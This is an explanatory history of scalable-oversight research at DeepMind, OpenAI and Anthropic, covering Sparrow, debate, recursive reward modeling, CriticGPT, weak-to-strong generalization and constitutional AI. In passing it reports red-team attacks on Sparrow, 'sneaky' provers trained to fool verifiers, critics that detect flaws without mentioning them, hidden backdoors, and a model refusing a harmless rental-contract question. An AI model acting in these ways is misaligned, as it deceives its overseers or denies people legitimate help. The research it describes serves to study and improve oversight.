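Six months later the team added quotation to a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it to answer questions in conversation, starting from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Irving was one of the project's three supervisors.

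The researchers broke "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on threatening statements. In one task, people read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies, with any evidence from the web shown beside them. In a second task, they received a single rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The researchers used the choices to train reward models for good replies, and the attacks to train another model to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to score well on both. The best version of Sparrow also drafted eight replies at each turn, half of them after a web search, and gave the one that the reward models scored highest.

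When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers checked about 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% of Sparrow's factual replies to be true or mostly true.

Raters agreed more when they judged one rule at a time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Glaese and colleagues measured agreement of 0.53 on specific rules and 0.37 on whether the same conversations were harmful in general. A reward model trained on specific rules also did better with half of the training examples than a general one did with all of them. The general question was still useful because at least 19 of 566 attempts to provoke harm of any kind turned up problems that no rule covered.

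Sparrow improved little or not at all on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected fewer attacks on these rules to protect the raters. The web search sometimes made matters worse by finding convincing support for a reply Sparrow should not have given.

Following the rules also did not make Sparrow fairer overall. It could avoid saying that women make bad scientists and still rarely mention a woman when asked for notable scientists. A rater who looks at one conversation at a time cannot see such a pattern. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

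### A chatbot as practice for debate

Glaese and colleagues chose a chatbot partly to gain experience with dialogue as a way of supervising models. They illustrated the idea with their own discussion of one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and then hinted that Sparrow could be the boyfriend. Sparrow replied that it could not feel love and was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first agreed that the reply was good. A third then noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender.

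Even the people who had built Sparrow needed several turns to judge two short replies. Glaese and colleagues expected that capable models could one day supply the corrections this required. They saw debate as the adversarial form of this help, but thought people and models would also need to cooperate, for example to clarify what someone meant.

### The racist poems

Irving told Reed another story about Sparrow that shaped his views. The model mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist replies. The team then trained it on some poetry because they wanted it to write poems. Afterward, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it would also write "incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

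Irving concluded that researchers should not count on good behaviour to generalise. A model trained as well as possible on known tasks may still behave horribly on a very different one until someone changes the data or the algorithm. He had already disagreed about this with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up, while Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human ability and superintelligence, where none of the training data would apply.

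Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model by later standards, and that a far more capable one would surely apply a ban on racism to poems. Irving replied that he had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it refused as though he were attempting a cyberattack. He accepted that generalisation may improve as models become more capable, but thought the labs relied on it too much.

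Both stories are anecdotes, and the second is about a model that was too cautious, a much milder fault. Together they show that training can err in either direction. They don't show that these errors become more dangerous as models improve, which is the part of Irving's argument that would matter most for superintelligence.

### Irving leaves for government

Irving joined the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in April 2024, a few months after his team's paper on doubly-efficient debate. He said he moved mainly because progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to government policy. He had also felt uneasy at the labs, because safety work there can speed up AI as well as make it safer. In 2026 he co-founded the alignment organisation Sequent, now called Resolution.

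Several people continued the work on debate at Google DeepMind. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the doubly-efficient debate paper, kept working on the theory and publishing with Irving. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel led the experiments, and Rohin Shah was the senior author. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), the lab's alignment group listed scalable oversight among its subteams.

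### Weak models judge strong ones

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether a debate between two strong models helps a weaker model find the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, played the debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small Gemma 7B. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, every question with one right and one wrong answer, and compared three arrangements:

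- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge then chooses.
- **Consultancy.** One model argues for a single answer and the judge asks it questions. Half of the time, the researchers assign it the wrong answer.
- **Direct answering.** The judge answers alone.

Earlier debate experiments had mostly used one reading test, in which the debaters can see a story and the judge cannot. Debaters can help the judge on that test just by quoting the story. Kenton and colleagues added problems in mathematics, logic and science for which the debaters and the judge have the same information, so the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning. They also included questions about images.

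| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, where only the debaters see the text | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B as judge |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions with images (Gemini 1.5 Pro as the only judge) | Better | No clear difference |

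Debate's advantage over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because a consultancy judge hears only one side, and half of the time it is the wrong one. But people who use a chatbot are often in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the structure of a consultancy.

Debate did not clearly beat direct answering, which is the harder comparison. On the reading questions, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. On the other questions, debate helped the two mid-strength judges only slightly or not at all. Their results matter most because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself.

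Debate did better in a version closer to real training, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. In consultancy, where the model argues without an opponent, the judge was about equally likely to be convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. In debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected some right ones.

An opponent's objections could change which answers training rewards. On the mathematics, logic and science questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. If a judge accepts every answer, training rewards 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones out of every 100. In a hypothetical case where an opponent's objections lead the judge to accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, training rewards about 67 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls from 16%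 to about 9%, but about 17 right answers go unrewarded.

Some of the other results were discouraging. Three-round debates helped the judge no more than one-round debates, although the theory of debate depends on longer exchanges settling harder questions. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate.

In the transcripts, the judge often seemed to be at fault. The researchers read 24 debates that even Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models would judge better if trained for it, because ordinary training gives them much more practice at answering questions than at weighing two arguments.

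In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later tested newer models on code and logic and found that debate beat the alternatives once the judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that such a threshold might exist for people, and Gemma 7B's poor results would be consistent with one.

The mixed results do not settle whether debate works as a training method. Kenton and colleagues prompted their models to argue but did not train them to win. The models had also been through RLHF, which rewarded honesty among other things and may have made them bad at lying. No people took part, so the study could not test whether human judges can follow arguments from a model more capable than they are.

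### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind set out its wider strategy in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "amplified oversight" for work of this kind and defines it by its goal, which is for a person to give feedback on an AI's output that is as good as if she understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision for as long as she liked.

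Their example is an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that the contract does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point them to a few lines, and they could quickly decide whether those lines are a problem.

The plan covers several ways of doing this, but Shah and colleagues intended to concentrate "most heavily on debate". They found its theory compelling, partly because it lets researchers study some of the problems of superhuman AI before such systems exist. Language models had also made experiments possible. Another approach, weak-to-strong generalization, relies on a strong model learning the right behaviour from flawed human labels. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about improving the labels through debate than about understanding and controlling how a model generalises. Irving,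 who had left DeepMind a year before the plan, had drawn a similar conclusion from Sparrow.

Debates with human judges would cost too much to run on everything a model does, so Shah and colleagues proposed that cheaper AI judges should cover the rest, both in training and in use. The plan therefore still relies partly on generalisation, because the AI judges have to handle cases that no person has checked. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the judges were unlikely to do this perfectly, and suggested that the judges should recognise when they are unsure and pass difficult cases to a more expensive check.

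The plan still had no solution for obfuscated arguments, or for good decisions that a model cannot explain because they rest on patterns in a huge amount of data that have no short description in words. Irving had found no answer to the second problem in 2019 either. Experiments were also hard to design, because ordinary RLHF handles easy tasks well enough, while models cannot argue usefully enough about very hard ones for training to start working.

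### What became of recursive reward modeling?

Leike left DeepMind in 2021 and continued the work at OpenAI. Recursive reward modeling did not remain a prominent research programme at DeepMind. Shah and colleagues discuss it only briefly in their plan, describing it as similar to iterated amplification and noting that somebody has to decide which simpler tasks the helpers should learn. Yet two of the six people who wrote the 2018 proposal, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, also co-wrote the plan.

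Parts of the idea reappeared under other names. Sparrow's raters judged one rule at a time, much as Leike's novelist would judge plot and spelling separately, but no chain of trained helpers assisted them. The 2025 plan comes closer with what it calls bootstrapping, in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the next. Unlike the helpers in Leike's series of agents, which advise a person, the older model can give the verdict itself.

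### The lab's position in 2026

Debate remained part of Google DeepMind's stated strategy. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommended the 2025 plan as the best account of their team's overall vision. They also wrote that much had changed in two years and that the team now concentrated more on "landing things in production", meaning putting safety measures into Google's actual systems. The plan had included debate as research, with its central problems unsolved. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside profile of the lab's safety work, lists an amplified oversight team and names Brown-Cohen among its researchers. In July 2026, he, Irving and their co-authors published the corrected proof for prover-estimator debate.

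## What did OpenAI do with recursive reward modeling after Jan Leike arrived?

Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, just as several of the people behind iterated amplification and debate were leaving. His new team built the kind of helper models that recursive reward modeling needs. One summarised books in stages, and others pointed out flaws in summaries and computer code, which helped people find mistakes they would otherwise have missed. But only the book project then trained a model on judgements that people made with a helper's assistance, and the extra training brought little benefit. In 2023 OpenAI made the work part of Superalignment, a larger programme that lasted ten months and also studied how well a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor.

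### The change of people in 2021

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 papers on amplification and debate, was leaving. In the following weeks, participants in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* listed Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Amanda Askell among the colleagues who had also left. Members of this group founded Anthropic. Participants in the discussion also shared the news that Leike had joined OpenAI and would lead its alignment team. Leike had previously spent four years at DeepMind, according to Filan.

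Christiano also left. In April 2021 he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on a new non-profit. According to TIME, it does theoretical research on alignment and develops tests for dangerous capabilities. There he worked, among other problems, on eliciting latent knowledge, or how to extract a model's knowledge when people cannot check its answers.

### Summarising a book in stages

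Before Christiano went, he and Leike both managed a project that taught a model to summarise whole novels. It ran into the difficulty Leike had described in 2018 with his fantasy novelist, because anyone who wants to judge a summary of a book has to read the book first. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, got round this in stages:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one.
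2. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the joined text.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

People trained the model in much the same way at every level, writing some summaries for it to imitate and then improving it with RLHF. At the upper levels, they read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book.

Each stage shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of eight, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then to about 1,560, then to about 195. A person judging the last step reads about 1,560 words instead of 100,000. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much.

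OpenAI's researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries tended to read like lists of events.

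A mistake in summarizing *Pride and Prejudice* shows how errors get past a human judge. In one passage, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person judging the next level up could not have caught this, because she was given the summary instead of the passage and told to judge the new summary only against the text she had.

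In 2018 Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors would accumulate from level to level, and here they did. Summaries of whole books got clearly lower ratings than the model's work on any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated mistakes. A summary can also lose a theme without any single mistake. If a novel builds up a character's resentment through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, and the final summary then leaves the resentment out.

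A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level. This could save labour, because the skill carried over to levels where nobody had supervised the model. But the result is less encouraging for recursive reward modeling, which depends on assisted supervision at the upper levels being useful. Wu and colleagues found reinforcement learning at those levels difficult, and their final model from the full tree was worse than the one before it.

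Wu and colleagues described the project as an instance of iterated amplification, and also of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the person judging the higher-level ones. The project left out two parts of amplification. A fixed program did all the splitting, so the results could not show whether people or models can learn to split up a task well, which Ought had tried to find out. Nobody trained a single model to go straight from a book to its summary, so there was also no distillation. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which is much shorter than a book.

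### A critic for summaries

The next project was closer to Leike's original idea, in which the helper has a different job from the model it helps to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft, a fact revealed only in the text's last words.

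The model learned to write critiques by imitating ones people had written. Saunders and colleagues then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight suggestions from the model.

| | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
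| Share of deliberately planted flaws they found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of their critiques of misleading summaries that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers found about 50% more flaws overall with the model's help. The planted flaws are the most informative part of the experiment, because someone had written those summaries to mislead and knew exactly what was wrong with them. Labellers still missed more than half of these flaws with the model's help. The last row suggests that they did not simply accept whatever the model proposed. People could do the task unaided in about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues called the result a proof of concept.

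They also tested whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. They had it write two summaries and choose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model scored each summary for how likely it was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticism was. If choosing by score yields better summaries than choosing by critique, the model may be detecting problems that it does not mention.

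On summaries, the model's scores picked better than its critiques did, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. This is a problem for recursive reward modeling, because a user cannot benefit from a helper that detects a flaw without mentioning it. Saunders and colleagues mention a more innocent explanation, that the model might give low scores to summaries written in the style of a careless labeller without having found any particular mistake. On simple addition and on a reading test, the critiques did better than the scores.

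Saunders and colleagues had built the equivalent of the 2018 agenda's critic, which names a plan's largest weakness, but they did not use it to train the summarising model, the equivalent of the planner. They suggested doing this next by having people use the critiques to judge summaries, then training the summarising model on those judgements. After that, researchers could train new critics to judge the existing ones.

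### A plan to automate alignment research

In August 2022 Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu explained how these projects fitted together. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate, and finally train models to do alignment research. The first step was already working. OpenAI had used about 20,000 hours of human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, and people preferred it to an ordinary model 100 times its size.

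The third part of the plan gave recursive reward modeling a narrower purpose. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had suggested that it might extend to a very general range of tasks. The plan stated that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working indefinitely, and that finding one was probably very difficult. Recursive reward modeling now only had to work well enough for people to supervise models doing alignment research, and those models would help find later methods.

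Leike defended the plan in an essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Much of his case depends on research being easier to judge than to produce. He cited NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as evidence. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of them would agree about 63% of the time.

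The essay also gives cases where judging is harder. Someone who controls the random numbers in a training run can hide a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will approve the code. Ordinary conference papers are seldom written to deceive, so agreement among their reviewers is little evidence of how well people would judge a model that was trying to deceive them.

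Leike also discussed a harder case from work on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model that is very good at predicting how molecules affect the body, but cannot explain its predictions, designs a drug. A helper of similar ability can't explain the drug either, so the user can't judge whether it is safe, and a clinical trial might miss side effects that take years to appear. For such cases, Leike proposed rejecting work that nobody can support with evidence. This would throw away some good results, but he thought this loss was acceptable for an automated researcher, since it would not have to compete with other products.

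The 2022 plan listed some of its own weaknesses. AI helpers could amplify small biases in their own judgement. A model just capable enough to help with alignment might also be too dangerous to use before it was aligned, in which case the plan would offer little help.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. The team first aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", many copies of which could then work on aligning superintelligence.

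Leike told Filan that he expected models to take over one kind of task after another, such as running an experiment or suggesting what to try next, rather than replace researchers one at a time. If models did 90% of the work, the same staff could get through ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times as much, provided they could keep up with their share.

Leike thought each task could be small, since a model suggesting a follow-up to a paper only needs to write a few good paragraphs, not pursue a goal for years. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires thinking about the whole project. Leike replied that the model could read about the larger aims in its instructions, while a person judged whether its suggestion looked better than her own ideas. This makes the model's task shorter but relies more on her judgement, because she has to recognise a good research direction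 before anyone knows where it leads.

Filan also asked what problems would be left for an automated researcher if people had to align it first. Leike answered that it would work on aligning its successor, which would then work on aligning the next one. This process resembles recursive reward modeling, with whole research teams in place of single helpers.

Assisted evaluation was one part of the programme. The team also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the models, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would detect them. The last part, which OpenAI called generalization, was to understand how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise.

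### Learning from a weak supervisor

Leike had been wary of generalization, writing in his essay that researchers should "try pretty hard to avoid having to rely on generalization at all". He warned that if people stopped evaluating a model on hard tasks and trusted it to carry over what it had learned on easy ones, they would be "flying blind" and might notice a failure far too late. He did think generalization could reduce the work of evaluation, as long as people could still check any result by working up through the helpers.

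In December 2023 his team published a study of what happens when such checks are not available. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model and had it teach a much larger one:

1. A weak model trains on correct answers to a task, then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. A strong model trains on the weak model's labels.
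3. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trains on correct answers.

The strong model might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that it already knew how to do the task and that the labels would only need to show it which task to do. They measured the share of the gap between the two models that it recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

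Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 90% when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap.

GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%, which would mean a score of 84% in the example.

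The method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. This was its weakest result and the one that matters most for RLHF, because reward models have to make this prediction. No single technique worked well on every kind of task. Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly on models more capable than people.

The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it will be. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text will exist for abilities beyond human level. A future model will also be trained on so much human writing that it may be very good at predicting human errors, and it could learn to reproduce them. GPT-4 was probably worse at imitating a small model's errors.

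Burns and colleagues contrasted their approach with the 2018 proposals, which all try to improve supervision. They accepted that supervision would be poor and asked how much a model could learn despite it. OpenAI continued to work on both approaches, but its emphasis had changed. Leike's team was now preparing for a case he had hoped to avoid, in which people could not evaluate the work even with help.

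### Leike resigns

Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. Leike publicly complained about the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He did not say that the research had failed, and he soon resumed it at Anthropic.

Computing power was one source of trouble. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. These sources described a commitment that OpenAI was not keeping, though OpenAI might have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, since the promise covered four years and the team existed for ten months.

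### CriticGPT

Two of the team's papers came out that summer, after the team had broken up. One extended the critic from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for real users' requests. Two of its lead authors, Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz, had earlier co-written the Sparrow and GopherCite papers at DeepMind.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted to train the critic with RLHF, which required people who could tell good critiques from bad ones. Because a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint about a program is right, the researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the same code, knowing about at least one bug that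 a good critique should mention. RLHF on these rankings turned a model from the GPT-4 family into CriticGPT.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time on programs with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. In 2022, people had still written more helpful critiques than OpenAI's model at the time.

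CriticGPT also raised trivial points and reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. This is some evidence for keeping a person in the process even when the model is the better reviewer.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. When a second person reviewed answers rated flawless without a critique, they found a serious problem 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the first group contains only answers in which it had already reported a problem.

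McAleese and colleagues called their method "only the first step of recursive reward modeling". CriticGPT corresponds to agent 1 in Leike's series. The second step would be to train a coding model on judgements that people made with CriticGPT's help, and check whether it wrote better code than one trained on unaided judgements. They considered this too expensive and assumed that better bug-finding would lead to a better model. They noted that it might not, because people who all rely on the same critic may all make the same mistakes. The study also used short programs and did not look at bugs spread across many parts of a large program.

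### Solutions that are easy to check

The other paper instead tried to make a model's work easier for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange until they were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

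Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the prover's latest solutions among its examples, and the next round begins.

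The verifier became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solutions easier to check, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, contractors could judge these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's, but not when it had used a ten-thousandth or an equal amount.

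This method is closest to debate among the 2018 proposals, but the helpful and sneaky provers never argue with each other. The verifier looks at one solution at a time, as in consultancy, which DeepMind compared with debate. Kirchner and colleagues place the method close to the complexity class NP, the level of RLHF.

It also needs problems with known answers, because the training rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Nobody has such answers for the tasks that recursive reward modeling was meant for. The result would be more useful if a model trained to write clearly about school mathematics also wrote clearly about harder work, but the experiment did not test that.

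### After the team

Many of the people who worked on these papers left OpenAI soon afterwards. Fortune (2024) later reported that Jeff Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and John Schulman were among those who had left by August 2024. By then, OpenAI had lost all three people who wrote the 2022 plan, as well as those listed first on the papers about book summaries, weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games.

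OpenAI has since also funded alignment research outside the company, giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers that the UK AI Security Institute created. The grant is for alignment research in general, not recursive reward modeling specifically. OpenAI argued that independent researchers could explore ideas outside the large labs, while the labs were better placed to do work that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power.

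Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the non-profit, but the OpenAI Foundation lists him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. When he was appointed, he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

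## What did Anthropic take from OpenAI, and what did it change?

Anthropic's founders included someone who had co-written both the amplification paper and the debate paper, but the people who had devised those methods went elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic kept the aim of using AI to help people supervise AI, but changed the methods. In 2022 they replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, guided by written principles. They also worked on a looser form of debate in which the judge reads every argument. Jan Leike joined in May 2024 to continue the programme he had led at OpenAI. By 2026, teams of Claude agents were running some alignment experiments on their own.

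### Who moved and who did not

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was first author of the 2016 paper that introduced the term "scalable oversight". He also co-wrote the 2017 preference paper and the 2018 papers on amplification and debate. Three others who left OpenAI around the same time had also contributed to this work. Chris Olah co-wrote the 2016 paper, Tom Brown co-wrote the preference paper, and Amanda Askell co-wrote the essay on testing debate with people. All four co-wrote the two papers on supervision that Anthropic published in late 2022.

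Anthropic's founders had objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, who led safety and policy at OpenAI from May to December 2020. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, gave the US Senate a broader reason in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), saying the founders believed that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade.

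Anthropic began with people who knew amplification and debate well, but without the two researchers who had led that work. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on debate, was already at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who had led the work on amplification, left OpenAI to start his own research organisation.

Irving remembers that when they were both at OpenAI, Amodei was more confident than he was that good behaviour would carry over to much more capable models. Irving told Reed that they had "literally sketched this on blackboards" in 2018 or 2019. He also thought "evaporative cooling" might help explain why people at the labs are more optimistic than he is, apparently meaning that those who doubt this kind of generalisation tend to leave.

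This account is one side's recollection from at least seven years later, and Amodei's published work does not fully match it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that the way models generalise from their initial training on text is "something of a black box" and might have unforeseen consequences. Amodei may not have written those words, but he was one of the paper's 51 authors.

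### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that turns down harmful requests and explains why. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained with RLHF, often refused to answer controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies. In constitutional AI, people write a short list of principles, and a model uses them to judge which answers are harmful.

Training starts from a model that has learned only to be helpful and will usually go along with a harmful request. In the first stage, it corrects its own answers:

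1. The model receives a request meant to provoke harm, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the job.
2. A written instruction asks what is harmful, unethical or illegal about that answer. The model writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. A second instruction asks for a new answer without the harmful content. The model now advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble.
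4. The model repeats the critique and the rewrite until it has made four revisions. Each time, the system picks one of 16 principles at random.
5. A fresh language model learns to give the revised answers straight away. It also trains on ordinary helpful answers, so that it stays useful.

The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of some of the raters:

1. The chatbot from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
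2. Another model reads both answers and one principle, such as a question about which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probability it assigns to each answer becomes the label.
3. A reward model trains on about 183,000 of these labels, together with about 135,000 comparisons in which people judged helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model.

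The first stage resembles one round of iterated amplification. The model improves its first answer over several steps, and a new model learns to give the improved answer in one step. But nobody splits the request into easier questions, and fixed instructions replace the person who coordinated the work in Christiano's version.

The critique step in constitutional AI resembles OpenAI's work earlier that year, when it trained a model to critique summaries. People in OpenAI's experiment read the critiques and decided whether they agreed, but nobody reads them in constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues found that many of their model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still usually less harmful. With large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference, but the researchers kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

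People still write the principles, judge helpfulness and test the finished chatbot, but they no longer compare answers for harm. Three months earlier, DeepMind had also divided harm into rules for its chatbot Sparrow, but people judged whether a reply broke a rule.

In tests with crowdworkers, Anthropic's new chatbot was less harmful than ones trained on human judgements of harm, at the same level of helpfulness, and it almost never dodged sensitive questions. The comparison was somewhat biased towards constitutional AI, because the testers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older chatbots had learned from raters who rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

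Constitutional AI mainly saved people's time, which was the problem Amodei and Olah had described in 2016. The experiment used only tasks that people can judge, such as recognising that advice on breaking into wifi is harmful. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision could extend to systems beyond human ability, provided that the supervisor's ability kept pace and that it stayed aligned. Christiano had set similar conditions for amplification. There was some evidence that supervisors could keep pace, because larger models were better at picking the better answer in 438 test comparisons. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match a reward model trained on human judgements. The experiment did not test whether a supervisor would stay aligned.

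"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" cites the 2018 work on amplification and debate, and its acknowledgements thank Christiano for discussions. But it describes its method as an extension of RLHF and credits the main ideas to Kaplan, who developed them in discussion with Askell, Yuntao Bai and Saurav Kadavath. The earlier proposals probably influenced the method's goal more than its procedure.

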